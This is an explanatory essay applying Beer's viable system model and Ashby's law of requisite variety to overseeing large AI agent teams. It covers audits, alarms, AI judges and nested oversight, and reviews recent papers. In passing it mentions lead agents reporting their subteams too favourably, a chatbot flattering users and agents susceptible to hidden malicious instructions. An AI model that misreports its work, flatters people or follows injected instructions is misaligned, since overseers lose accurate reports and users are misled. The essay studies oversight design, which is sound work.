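# Can recursively self-governing agent teams keep oversight variety matched to what they do?

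## Background: agent teams, oversight and Beer's model of organisation

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It takes an action, such as editing a file, running a program or messaging another agent, reads the result, and chooses the next action. An agent team is several agents working on a shared task, often with some directing others. These teams are now too large for a person to follow action by action. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. A person who watched for all 88 hours and divided the time equally would have had less than 32 seconds for each agent.

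Nobody runs a large company by watching every employee, and there is a long literature on how companies, armies and hospitals stay under control without such monitoring. One answer comes from Stafford Beer (1926–2002), a British operations researcher who applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, to management. His viable system model sets out the functions an organisation needs to survive. In it, every unit that does the organisation's work governs itself and has the same internal structure as the larger unit around it. Some writers now propose this design for overseeing large agent teams.

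Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, traced the idea to 1947–48, when he was an army psychologist running a unit of 180 illiterate soldiers. He noticed that his descriptions of individual men seemed to apply to the unit as a whole. He worked on the idea for about the next thirty years, in the steel industry, as a consultant and, from 1971 to 1973, for the government of Chile on Project Cybersyn.

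### Variety, attenuation and amplification

Beer built the model on variety, a quantity he took from the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby. A system's variety is the number of distinguishable states it can show, or the logarithm of that number. If each of ten agents is at any moment working, waiting, stuck, or doing something it should not, the team has 4^10 possible states, which is a little over a million, or 20 bits in base-2 logarithms. An overseer who can only let the whole team run or stop it has two possible responses, or one bit.

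The overseer here is a regulator, meaning something that chooses responses to keep outcomes acceptable. Ashby's law of requisite variety is, roughly, that a regulator needs enough distinct responses to keep outcomes within bounds despite the disturbances it faces. An overseer whose only response is a switch that stops all ten agents doesn't have enough, because it has to stop nine working agents to deal with one that is stuck.

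Beer saw two ways to close such a gap. Attenuation reduces the variety that reaches the overseer. A screen that shows only the number of stuck agents has eleven possible readings, from zero to ten, instead of a million. Amplification increases the variety of responses available to the overseer. A separate switch for each agent gives 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. A standing instruction can also amplify, with less effort. For example, "any agent stuck for ten minutes hands its task to another" is one sentence, but it produces a different response to each pattern of stuck agents.

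What an overseer can see has to fit what it can do. With the screen just described, the 1,024 switch combinations are nearly useless, because a count of stuck agents does not show which switch to press. Beer gave Ashby an example of the opposite mismatch from Ashby's own profession, psychiatry. Psychiatrists had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so the extra names did not help them manage the illnesses. A detailed monitor of an agent team has the same defect if the only decision it can inform is whether to switch the team off.

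Many devices attenuate and amplify at once. One of Beer's favourite examples was the rule of the road, which he discussed in a taped seminar session that is also titled *The Viable System Model*. "Keep to the left" gives the police a huge amount of regulatory power for one short statement, and it removes most of the ways in which drivers might otherwise behave. (The session belongs to LJMU's *The Falcondale Collection*, nine tapes of Beer teaching a small group at a hotel in Wales; LJMU is Liverpool John Moores University.)

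In an earlier session of the same seminar, *The Elemental Organisational Unit*, Beer argued that managers always start at a disadvantage, because the environment has far more variety than the process they run, and the process has far more than they do. They must therefore ignore most of what happens. Management does not record that the person on machine number 6 has blue eyes, he said, but eyes become important if somebody starts using welding equipment nearby. Whoever designs an attenuator is guessing what will matter later, and much of the trouble with reports from large organisations begins with that guess.

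### The five systems in one agent team

Beer's model has five numbered parts. To illustrate what each one does, suppose sixty agents build and run booking software for a chain of clinics. One subteam writes the appointment calendar, another handles payments and a third sends reminders to patients. Each subteam has a lead agent that assigns its work, and a coordinating agent directs the three leads. Two engineers and a manager at the clinic chain are responsible for the whole team.

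System One is the work itself, which Beer described to the seminar as "what you are in business for". The three subteams belong to it because they produce and run the software, so an agent that only advised them would be outside it. Each subteam consists of an operation, a local overseer (here the lead agent), and the part of the outside world that the operation deals with.

Left alone, self-governing units get in each other's way. Suppose the calendar subteam renames a field in the appointment record. The payments subteam rewrites its code to match, which breaks one of the calendar's tests, so the calendar subteam restores the old name. Both are doing their jobs, yet the cycle could keep repeating. System Two is whatever damps such oscillation, for instance a shared definition of the appointment record and a queue that admits one change at a time. Beer had met the problem in a steelworks,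 where one department would want ten tonnes an hour and its supplier would offer the whole lot on a Friday afternoon. He was 23 and in charge of production control. Much older managers would not take orders from him, but they would accept a schedule that sorted out the muddle. His model case of System Two was the school timetable, which stops five hundred people from arriving in the same room without, in his experience, making any teacher feel victimised.

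System Three is the first part of the model with a view of all the team's work, and it covers what Beer called the "inside and now". In the clinic team, the coordinating agent does most of this, dividing computing time among the subteams and moving agents between them. It may also shut down a subteam that is doing well, as in Beer's example of senior managers who close a profitable unit because the money would earn more elsewhere. The unit's own manager has neither the information nor the incentive to make that decision.

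System Three depends on what the leads report, and a lead agent can be mistaken about its own subteam or describe it too favourably. Beer therefore added an audit channel, System Three Star, which his 1985 handbook *Diagnosing the System* describes as sporadic, high-variety intervention in actual operations. To use it, the coordinating agent or one of the engineers picks one recent change to the payments code, opens the files, reruns the tests and reads the log of what the agents did, without first asking the lead for a summary. Doing this for every change would swamp the auditor, so the audits have to be sporadic. Reading the leads' summaries more carefully would not count as an audit. Beer warned that people applying his model were most likely to make mistakes with Systems Two and Three Star.

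System Four looks at the outside world and the future. For the clinic software, this means watching for a coming change in privacy law, a card company's plan to retire its old interface, or a rival product that patients like better. Beer's cautionary example was a maker of buggy whips who improved his machinery and leather and cut his costs, but could not understand why he was losing money while motor cars replaced buggies. Each subteam watches its own part of the environment to some extent, but Beer insisted that these separate watches do not add up to a view of the whole organisation's environment. The managers of an insurer's Canadian branch may consider a new office in Saskatchewan, but it is not their job to consider whether the company should start up in Borneo.

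System Five settles policy and identity. It decides what the organisation is for, and it balances the demands of the present (System Three) against those of the future (System Four). In the clinic team, the manager and the engineers do this when they decide, for example, whether the software should ever hold medical notes. Beer expected System Five to spend much more time watching that balance than issuing orders. He wrote in the 1989 paper that it tends to fail because its people have usually come up through System Three, so when something breaks they dive into the problem they understand and never return to System Five's work. In the clinic team, this would happen if an engineer spent the week fixing payment code alongside the agents and neglected policy.

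These are functions rather than posts on an organisation chart, so one agent can perform several of them and several people can share one. Safety involves all five. When a student in the seminar asked where it belonged, Beer and the group found it in the ethos at the top, in binding rules passed down the line of command, in checks through the audit channel and, above all, in System Two, because everyone who walks between parts of a site needs the same understanding of when to wear a hard hat.

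The remaining part of the design is the algedonic signal, named after the Greek words for pain and pleasure. It is an alarm that bypasses intermediate levels to reach someone able to act. In *Brain of the Firm*, the 1972 book that introduced the model, Beer explained it using the example of a fail-safe device that switches off a whole plant when some critical variable passes its limit, "without knowing why it has happened". Suppose the clinic software starts charging patients twice at two in the morning. The payments lead notices more errors than usual, classes them as temporary and assigns an agent to work on them. An algedonic signal would be a counter that, at twenty duplicate charges in an hour, suspends card payments and phones an engineer, whatever the lead has concluded. The engineer learns that something is badly wrong but still has to find out what.

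Graves (2018), in *Pervasives and the VSM algedonic link*, gives two further examples: the stop-the-line signal on an assembly line and the error message that passes up through the layers of a computer program. He adds that standard diagrams of the model often omit the channel, and that this can leave serious gaps in a design. In the definition he quotes, the alarm moves up one level at a time, typically after a timeout that gives the unit a fixed period to solve the problem itself. The length of that period matters a great deal when agents can do the damage in minutes.

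The audit channel and the algedonic signal both bypass the summaries that units write about themselves. Audits are manageable because they happen rarely, although each carries a great deal of detail. An algedonic signal can come at any moment, but it carries so little detail that even a busy person can take it in.

### Opening up a subteam

Recursion, in Beer's sense, is the nesting of self-governing units inside larger units with the same structure. He stated as a theorem that any viable system contains, and is contained in, a viable system. The five functions therefore appear again inside the payments subteam. Its System One is three small groups of agents, which handle card charges, refunds and invoices. A booking sheet for the shared test server keeps the groups from overwriting each other's trials (System Two). The lead agent divides the work among them (System Three) and occasionally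 reruns a refund from start to finish to check the refund group's account of it (System Three Star). One agent reads the card companies' technical notices (System Four). The subteam's written brief, which the lead interprets, sets its purpose (System Five). Some of these functions may be very slight at the lower levels. Beer gave the example of a Lancashire weaving shed, where System Four is the boss having a good idea about once a month.

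Nesting saves managers' attention. *Diagnosing the System* gives the example of a corporation with six divisions, each made up of six companies. A full study needs one chart for the corporation, six for the divisions and thirty-six for the companies. The corporation's chart shows the divisions as black boxes and leaves out the companies, because the people at the top deal with what each division does and leave its inner workings to the division. The total amount of managing does not shrink, but no single manager has to do more than a small part of it. Beer tries to make this exact in his axioms of management, which equate the variety of the units with the variety of what holds them together.

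In human organisations, the nesting ends at individuals. In a seminar, Beer traced it from national defence to the army, then through regiments, battalions and companies to platoons of about thirty soldiers, and remarked in passing that "you don't have organisations of computers". An agent team comes close to being one. In his 1989 paper, Beer did allow that the theory may apply to entirely inanimate systems such as computer networks, and he cited a colleague who had mapped it on to cells and honeybee colonies. Still, the organisations he worked in were made of people, who can be embarrassed, can resign, and talk to each other informally. *Brain of the Firm* describes at length how foremen in different departments warned each other of delays well before the official channels could have carried the news. Whether agents supply anything equivalent is an empirical question.

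### How much freedom a unit has

"Self-governing" suggests more independence than Beer intended. In *Brain of the Firm*, an autonomous branch is one that is responsible for its own regulation. Beer wanted such branches because a firm would soon stop functioning if its senior managers had to think about every smallest decision. Corfield (2023), in *Stafford Beer*, records Beer's rule as maximum autonomy for the parts, where maximum means "short of threatening the integrity of the whole". Beer also put the rule to the seminar in terms of restriction, saying that variety should be restricted as far as the identity of the system requires, and no further.

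Beer used breathing as an illustration. The body regulates it without conscious thought, and nobody could hold a conversation otherwise. But a person about to miss a bus will gulp in air and run, briefly overriding the normal rhythm for a good reason. Beer thought that most trouble in industry came from managers who overrode things they should have left alone, or whose effects they did not understand. He wanted each decision made at the most junior level that had the information for it, and he complained that in practice decisions are passed up for bad reasons, such as somebody wanting another person to take the blame.

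Beer also warned that a parent organisation can interfere too little. Autonomy "does not mean zero interference", he wrote in the 1989 paper, and a company that buys another and leaves all of the acquired company's variety intact is very likely to become the target of a reverse takeover. Under this rule, the clinic team's payments subteam could choose its own programming methods and test schedule, but could not change the appointment record on its own or switch off the duplicate-charge alarm.

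However, the rule limits a unit's freedom without giving anyone a way to detect when the unit has exceeded that limit. To judge whether a subteam threatens the whole, the coordinating agent or the engineers need to know what the subteam is doing, but the arrangement was meant to spare them from knowing most of this. In Beer's design, the audit channel and the algedonic signal have to supply the missing information.

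### Three tests

Beer claimed that his five functions are necessary and sufficient for an organisation to survive, and he reported that the pattern held as he and others mapped more organisations on to it. These mappings support the claim less than they seem to, because the model is hard to falsify. Beer granted in the same paper that nobody can prove a model, only try to falsify it, yet his handbook advises that there is no correct interpretation of this one, only more or less useful ones. After a failure, an analyst can nearly always find a fault in one of the five functions. His list of applications ranges from a bakery to national governments, but he compiled it from whatever recollections and records he had to hand, and he did not claim success in bringing about massive change. A fair test of the design therefore needs criteria that do not depend on Beer's vocabulary, and three are enough.

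The first is whether each overseer's load stays bounded as the team grows. If the clinic software expands from three subteams to thirty, an extra level of coordinating agents can keep the number of units under each overseer small. That helps only if each unit also sends up few reports, disputes and alarms. The number of pairs of subteams that can clash grows from 3 to 435, so a design that sends every clash to the top level will overload it, even if the teams are neatly nested.

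The second is whether serious local failures reach someone able to act in time. An alarm about duplicate charges does little good if it reaches an engineer who lacks the authority to suspend payments. Acting in time is harder with agents than with people because agents work so fast. OpenAI's team, for example, finished in 88 hours, before a first weekly review would have taken place.

The third is whether anyone sees failures of the whole system that don't show up in any single unit. Suppose the calendar subteam releases an appointment if the patient hasn't paid within ten minutes, while the payments subteam keeps retrying a declined card for fifteen minutes. Both rules are reasonable, both subteams pass all their tests, and an audit of either one would find its code in order. Some patients would still pay for appointments that the calendar had already given to someone else.

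## What Ashby's law requires of an overseer

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) derived the law of requisite variety from a two-player game. D, the source of disturbances, moves first and picks a row of a table. R, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome, and R wins if it is the one R wants.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
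| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

If R wants *a*, R answers 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, and wins every time. R could force *b* or *c* just as reliably.

Here R has as many moves as D. To study what happens when R has fewer, Ashby considered tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. If R always makes the same move in such a table, each disturbance produces a different outcome, so all of D's variety gets through. Each of R's moves can also produce *a* against at most one disturbance. With nine rows and three columns, any one outcome can cover at most three rows, so R needs at least three outcomes to cover all nine. In general, r rows and c columns leave at least r/c different outcomes. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of D minus the variety of R.

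Counting treats a daily disturbance and a once-a-century one alike. Ashby therefore gave a second form of the law in terms of entropy, written H, which measures in bits how uncertain an event is on average, given how often each possibility occurs. Write H(R|D) for the uncertainty about the response that remains for someone who already knows the disturbance. Then

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R),

because each side equals the joint entropy of D and R. The ban on merging becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), where E is the outcome: for a given response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The left-hand side above is therefore no greater than H(R) + H(E|R). That sum is the joint entropy of R and E, which can't exceed H(R) + H(E). Rearranging gives

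H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

When the disturbance fully determines the response, H(R|D) is zero and the law takes its usual form, H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

The term H(R|D) matters for oversight because it subtracts out variety in the responses that is unrelated to the disturbance. If an overseer picks responses at random, H(R) may be large, but H(R|D) is then just as large and the outcomes are no steadier. Only the difference between the two, which is the information the response carries about the disturbance, can lower the bound.

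### Sixty-four faults and eight responses

Suppose the engineers who maintain the clinic booking software face 64 kinds of fault and have 8 responses, such as restarting a service or restoring yesterday's version. If each response leads to a different outcome for every fault, at least 64/8 = 8 different outcomes remain, or 6 − 3 = 3 bits. When only one outcome is acceptable, the engineers can reach it for at most 8 of the 64 faults. But the law sets a minimum number of outcomes, whether or not they are acceptable. If the clinics can accept any of eight outcomes, say a slower page or a reminder sent an hour late, the same eight responses might be enough.

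If the 64 faults fall into 8 classes of 8, and one response cures every fault in a class, then the outcome "working normally" appears eight times in each column, which breaks the rule against repeats. Ashby extended the law to such tables by subtracting log k, where k is the number of times an outcome can appear in a column. The bound becomes 6 − 3 − 3 = 0 bits, so eight responses can bring every fault to the same good outcome. The engineers still have to recognise the class, but they don't need to know which of its eight faults has occurred. So an overseer's variety has to match only the differences that require different responses.

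People often quote the law without this allowance, as a rule that the controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that this stronger rule is false in general. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which restates the law for AI agents, also omits the allowance. Omitting it makes overseeing a large agent team look harder than it may be.

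However, an overseer can also group too many faults together. Suppose that restarting the payments service cures seven of the eight faults in a class, but with the eighth it sends every pending charge again. The engineers now need to tell that fault from the other seven, and they also need a ninth response unless one of the existing eight suits it. The entropy form can hide such a fault because entropy depends on how often each fault occurs, not on how much harm it does. A fault that accounts for one incident in a thousand contributes about 0.01 bits to H(D), whether it misspells a name or charges every patient twice.

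### What has to reach the overseer

An overseer can fit a response to a fault only after learning something about the fault. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. He connected this limit with a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, which states that a correction channel can remove no more noise from a message than the amount of information the channel carries. Ashby noticed the connection only after finding his own law, as he recounted in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (reprinted in 1991).

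An exercise in the 1956 book shows how the narrowest point between a disturbance and the response to it limits control. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers bring in intelligence, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at 2 bits a letter. Together they deliver 576,000 bits a day, against the enemy's 10 million. Hiring more signallers would not be enough, because the general can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, or 360,000 bits.

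The source of an overseer's information also matters. Ashby called a regulator error-controlled if it receives information about a disturbance only through the damage to the outcome, and he showed that such a regulator can't be perfect. The better it keeps the outcome steady, the less information it receives about the disturbance. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow. One centre in its brain triggers heat production only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin detect a cold wind earlier, so the cow can respond before its temperature drops. The duplicate-charge alarm in the clinic software is error-controlled, because it sounds only after twenty charges have gone wrong. An overseer who saw the faulty change to the payment code could act before the first wrong charge.

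In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested these ideas on AI judges, which are language models that check the output of other models. A judge that gives a score from 1 to 5 can transmit at most 2.32 bits per verdict, and the scores in their experiment carried 1.56. A written report can carry far more, but performance followed the accuracy of the reports rather than their size in bits. In one experiment, models revised their answers after reading a judge's report, and a program measured the share of the original requirements that the answers met. That share fell from 84% to 70% when the judge had not seen the requirements. It rose to 87% when the models were simply told to revise, with no report, and to 90% when they received an accurate list of the unmet requirements.

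That judge was an unusual case because it did not see the task at all. But in an exploratory test, a judge that saw the user's request and lacked only the detailed constraints did nearly as much damage. Greater ability did not make up for missing information. Three judges were tested on answers in which human annotators had marked the errors, and were scored on a scale that combines errors found with false alarms avoided. The most capable judge scored 0.217 without the source documents, while a mid-tier judge that had them scored 0.336. For an agent team, this suggests that replacing a coordinating agent with a stronger model will help little if it still reads only the leads' summaries.

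### When the system is much larger than its regulator

Ashby expected the law to matter most where a small regulator faces a very large system. He attributed the difficulty to the variety of the disturbances rather than to size itself. Variety tends to grow with size because each additional part brings its own uncertain starting state and its own contact with the outside world. If the regulator's channel capacity can't grow, rearranging the regulator internally will not raise the limit on how much it can control, and somebody has to decide what to leave uncontrolled. Ashby wrote that an economist or ecologist in this position should aim to get near that limit and not hope to pass it.

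According to Ashby, a regulator with too little capacity can accept lower standards or acquire more capacity. Otherwise it has to discover a constraint, a pattern that makes the real variety of the disturbances smaller than it first appeared. He called this "the would-be regulator's only hope".

Repetition is one such pattern. Suppose a water bath faces 400 disturbances in a year, each of them a draught, sunshine or a cold object. They could come in 3^400 different sequences, but a machine with three rules can handle them all. Ashby estimated the gain for a thermostat. If it corrects the bath's temperature 100 times a day, it makes 36,500 one-bit decisions a year. If designing it takes a selection of 1,000 bits, the thermostat amplifies the designer's selection about 36-fold over that year.

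This is consistent with the law. Ashby compared it with a crane, whose driver moves a lever while coal or oil supplies the power. The law rules out magnifying regulation directly, just as conservation of energy rules out magnifying power directly, but it allows regulation to be supplemented from another source. In the thermostat's case, the water supplies the missing information by acting on the device without going through the designer. In Ashby's larger example, twenty men must keep two thousand rooms at a steady temperature and humidity. They may fail if they work the controls themselves, yet succeed as mechanics who maintain two thousand air-conditioners. A doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy could claim to regulate the rooms at a third level.

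Ashby's air-conditioner example holds only if the mechanics have enough capacity to keep the machines working properly, a condition he stated but did not dwell on. An air-conditioner can fail in relatively few ways, and it can't reinterpret its instructions. A lead agent that regulates a subteam can do more good than an air-conditioner, but also more unexpected harm. If lead agents can fail in ways as varied as the problems they handle, the engineers above them gain little by delegating to them.

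Another useful constraint is what Ashby called reducibility, where a system divides into parts that do not affect each other. An overseer can then search the parts in groups. Ashby put finding one particular atom in the visible universe at roughly one choice in 10^73, but a searcher who could halve the possibilities every second would need just over four minutes. By the same method, an overseer could find one faulty agent among 10,000 with fourteen yes-or-no tests, if testing a group shows whether it contains the fault. But this search would miss the double-booked appointments in the clinic software, because the fault lies in neither the calendar subteam nor the payments subteam. Later theorists extended the law to count variety separately at different scales, which is relevant to failures of this kind.

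### What an agent can do and what it will do

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will actually do in operation. A heating system may have the power to warm a room in a blizzard but run on settings that never use full power. The paper applies Ashby's law to effective variety. Speed matters too, since a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year can't regulate a room, however strong the heater.

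An overseer may have many more responses available than it actually uses. An engineer with a separate switch to stop each agent may never use any of them, because stopping an agent delays a release and the engineer's manager dislikes delays. The engineer's effective variety is then close to zero.

The distinction is just as useful for the agents being overseen. An agent that can run any command on a server has enormous intrinsic variety, but it will never issue most of those commands. Removing its access to the payment database reduces what it can do, which an engineer can check by testing the access controls. Training or instructing it to leave the database alone reduces only what it will do, and the engineer has to infer the result from its behaviour. Chin and colleagues warn that people may not know the relevant varieties in advance, especially where norms and knowledge shift, so varieties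 that match today may not match later.

Narrowing an agent's behaviour also limits its ability to adapt. Chin and colleagues argue that enforcing alignment between a unit and the organisation above it usually reduces the unit's effective variety. If a delivery company dictates every turn its drivers take, they become easier to predict but less able to get round a closed road. In the clinic team, a ban on changing the rules for declined cards would make the payments subteam easier to oversee, but the subteam could not then adapt when a card company changed its system. This is Beer's problem of how much freedom to give a unit, which Ashby's law does not resolve.

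### Whether a good overseer needs a model

Writers on AI oversight often pair Ashby's law with the good regulator theorem. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposed control architecture for companies' AI agents, greatly overstates what Conant and Ashby proved when it says that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of that system. That claim would mean that anyone overseeing an agent team needs something like an internal copy of the team.

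In Conant and Ashby's set-up, the state of the system and the regulator's response together determine the outcome, and regulation is successful when the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. If a regulator's responses in some state sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another, shifting probability towards one of these outcomes would make the overall distribution more uneven and so lower its entropy. Such a regulator can't be optimal. In any given state, then, all the responses an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome, so it can keep one of them and discard the rest without changing the outcome. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state of the system, which they call a model.

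Such a model can contain very little information about the team. A coordinating agent could shut down the whole team at every moment, whatever the team is doing. The outcome would never vary, so its entropy would be zero, and "always shut down" assigns one response to every state. By these definitions, the agent is an optimal regulator with a model of the team. Conant and Ashby also acknowledged that their result covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and that others, though needlessly complex, may do equally well without being models.

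For this reason, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, judge that the 1970 paper does not strictly establish the claim in its title. They note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent internal model. Their replacement theorem shows that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as new input arrives. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the original theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings. A newer and stronger proof shows that agents able to pursue a wide range of multi-step goals must contain approximate models of their environment. Kumar and colleagues report that even the researchers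 who proved this reject Conant and Ashby's interpretation of the 1970 theorem.

A more modest requirement still holds despite the criticism. An overseer must be able to tell apart any two situations that need different responses. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which an AI assistant, asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, replied that the passages it had retrieved did not allow an answer, although one of them gave a price range. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs, but flagged the error once it had the passages. Without the passages, the judge cannot distinguish a correct "I can't tell" from a mistaken one, so any fixed verdict is wrong in one of the two cases.

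### The charge of tautology and the problem of measurement

Critics have called Ashby's law a tautology, and in a sense Ashby agreed. He wrote that it "owes nothing to experiment", because it concerns which arrangements of a table are possible, much as four objects can form a square and three cannot. He thought the law was hardly worth stating in simple cases, but expected it to be useful in systems too complicated for intuition. His example of a simple case was a press photographer with twenty subjects that need different exposures, who needs a camera with at least twenty settings.

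Beer replied that "all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong", and that if the law were a truism, managers would not constantly act as if it were false. The first half of the reply is sound, because a theorem can be true by definition and still be informative. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, a notebook page last updated in 2025, describes the law as a very simple theorem of information theory with profound consequences.

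The second half is weaker. Beer claimed that monetary controls lack the variety to regulate an economy, tax law the variety to regulate evasion, and police procedures the variety to suppress crime, but he didn't count the disturbances or responses in any of these cases. If the only evidence of insufficient variety is that control failed, then attributing the failure to insufficient variety adds no information. Ashby could be just as loose. He applied the law to Hitler's control of Germany, which he put at "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he added that the future would have to test whether this was true.

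The two men also disagreed about what the law applies to. Beer applied it to whole blocks of variety, such as a management and the operation it manages, as well as to the channels between them. According to Beer, Ashby was never satisfied with this extension, probably because he thought requisite variety had a practical meaning only where information is transmitted. The dispute matters for Beer's model because its axioms balance blocks of variety against each other. An engineer can calculate the capacity of a reporting form with five boxes, but it is much less clear how to quantify the variety of a whole payments subteam.

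An agent has no single variety to measure, because variety, as Ashby stressed, depends on the observer. A semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions, has 64 states for a nearby observer but only 36 for a distant one who can't tell the arms apart. Ashby used a figure of 10 bits a word in one exercise. At that rate, a 200-word message from an agent has a variety of 2,000 bits, nearly all of it in wording that no overseer needs to react to. A useful count has to start with a list of the outcomes that matter and the responses each one requires.

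Researchers who have tested the theory on AI haven't made such a count either. Kumar and colleagues describe requisite variety in a typical AI judge as "unstated and unmeasured". As a stand-in, they varied the share of an instruction's constraints that the judge could see. With none visible, the judge's feedback worsened the answers by 0.120 on their measure of net change. The feedback improved the answers by 0.042 with 63% visible and by 0.048 with all visible, so most of the benefit was already present at 63%. They wrote down 83 predictions in advance and tested 81. Fifty went in the expected direction, but only 32 met the numerical bar, and most of the quantitative predictions derived from the theory failed. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law only qualitatively, to argue that a single audit can't be the sole check on agents that keep generating new behaviour.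 It calls this an application rather than an information-theoretic proof.

Sampling an agent's behaviour would partly measure its effective variety, but it is worst at finding the rare behaviours that an overseer most needs to know about. If a harmful action never appears in 1,000 test runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence and assuming the tests resemble the real work. At that rate, about thirty agents in a team of 10,000 would take the action if each did one comparable task.

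## The argument that self-governing units let oversight grow with the work

Ashby's law limits what any single overseer can handle, so a growing agent team will eventually become too much for one overseer. Beer's design is meant to avoid this by giving each new group of agents its own overseer, who settles most of what happens in the group. The people at the top should then have about as much to deal with as before. Beer set this idea out in formal rules, and two works from 2026 apply it to AI.

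### Beer's rules

*Glossary of rules for the viable system* states that Beer's recursive system theorem applies only "in a recursive organizational structure", a condition that summaries tend to drop. With this condition, the theorem is close to a definition of recursion and does not show that an organisation must be recursive to survive. Beer believed that it must be, but his only evidence was his mappings.

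Beer thought the theorem had a mathematical basis. He recalled in 1989 that he had first written the model in set theory, which hardly anyone studied properly, and had then redrawn it as diagrams that were "rigorous mathematics in themselves". Such a diagram can show that one chart will serve for two levels if they share a structure, but whether a particular agent team has that structure is an empirical question.

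The diagrams also set no limit on the nesting. Beer extended it down to cells and molecules and up to the planet and its universe. In an agent team, the nesting ends at single agents, which contain no smaller overseers, so control of a single agent has to come from its training, its permissions or the overseer above it.

Under the first axiom of management, the variety that units generate by running their own operations equals the variety that six kinds of link absorb. Beer's 1985 handbook identifies these links as two command channels, coordination (System Two), the audit channel, the direct connections between the units' operations, and the connections between their environments. In the clinic team, the payments subteam cannot charge for an appointment that the calendar subteam has not created. This direct connection between their operations restrains the payments subteam without anyone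 giving an order. Because the two totals are equal, the more variety that coordination, audits and working connections absorb, the less commands have to absorb. This is Beer's formal reason for expecting a well-arranged organisation to need few orders.

The law of cohesion applies a similar balance to each pair of neighbouring levels. The variety in the units that the upper level's System Three can reach equals the variety that the units' own managements together produce. In the clinic software example, how well the coordinating agent can oversee the subteams therefore depends on what the three leads make available to it. Two further axioms apply within the upper level, where System Three's variety should match System Four's and System Five absorbs whatever variety is left.

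Beer posited these axioms and the law of cohesion without proving them. Ashby's law has a proof, but it is an inequality, and Beer's equalities don't follow from it. It is also unclear whether the equalities describe every organisation or only good ones. Under Beer's first principle of organisation, the varieties of management, operation and environment "tend to equate", and designers should bring this about with the least damage to people and the least cost. If "tend to equate" describes every organisation, the balance arrives whatever anyone does. For example, if the coordinating agent can't keep up with thirty subteams, the subteams may break each other's code until work stalls. Their variety will then have fallen to a level the coordinating agent can handle, so the equality would hold even though the clinics had no working software.

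### Two versions for AI

*The CASE Framework* adapts Beer's recursion as "federated supervision". Each functional team in a company, such as procurement, runs the complete oversight loop for the agents it owns, within limits that the company sets. *The CASE Framework* proposes this to remove the bottleneck that forms when one central office reviews everything. It also divides supervision into tiers: agents handle routine deviations themselves, an AI system investigates anomalies, and people decide what remains. These people receive a short packet with the agent's goal, a score for how far it deviated, a proposed remedy and a link to the full record. The most severe alarms skip the tiers and page an executive.

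The local overseers in this version are at least partly human, because the company trains its functional teams to supervise their own agents. The paper draws on its writers' experience of running such platforms in large companies. They report that once they had automated the release of new agents, the limit on growth became how fast the company could build oversight. They give no figures, but the observation counts against the idea that nested oversight grows by itself. Somebody has to set up a working oversight loop for each new group of agents, so a company that automates releases but not this setup will fall behind on oversight.

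The other version nests very different kinds of things. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, discuss artificial general intelligence, a contested term for AI that can handle roughly as wide a range of tasks as people can. They think the most plausible route to it is through nested systems, with models inside agents, agents inside platforms, platforms inside institutions, and institutions inside regulation and infrastructure. Each level needs its own means of coordination, regulation and adaptation. They argue that local autonomy is unavoidable because no centre can process enough variety to direct every action. They also add Beer's point that autonomy has a limit, because a wholly autonomous unit would no longer belong to the larger system.

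Fletcher and Khan use the model mainly for diagnosis. For example, they trace a chatbot's habit of flattering its users to a weak System Five, and its vulnerability to malicious instructions hidden in its input to weak Systems Two and Three. As with Beer's own mappings, there is no test of whether these diagnoses are right, and an analyst could assign the same faults to other functions. Their point that nested levels have to react fast enough for one another is more useful. They judge that the companies that own the leading models are generally too slow to govern their own products.

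### From delegation to a bounded load

Neither version sets the argument out in full. It needs four premises:

1. Each unit deals with most of its disturbances itself.
2. Only a small remainder goes up to the next level.
3. The local overseers are competent and serve the whole organisation.
4. What goes up contains what matters.

If units settle most matters themselves and pass few up, nobody at the top has too much to do. But the argument also depends on competent local overseers and informative reports. Without them, those at the top may have little to do only because they don't hear about problems.

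Suppose 1,000 agents do the work and each overseer has a span of ten, meaning that they are responsible for ten agents or ten lower-level overseers. The team needs 100 local overseers, 10 above them and 1 at the top, or 111 in total. A team of 10,000 needs 1,111 overseers but only one more level. Oversight therefore grows in proportion to the work, with about one overseer for every nine agents. If AI agents fill the lowest level of oversight in the larger team, people can fill the 111 positions above it. If a person fills only the top position, that person relies on 1,110 AI overseers.

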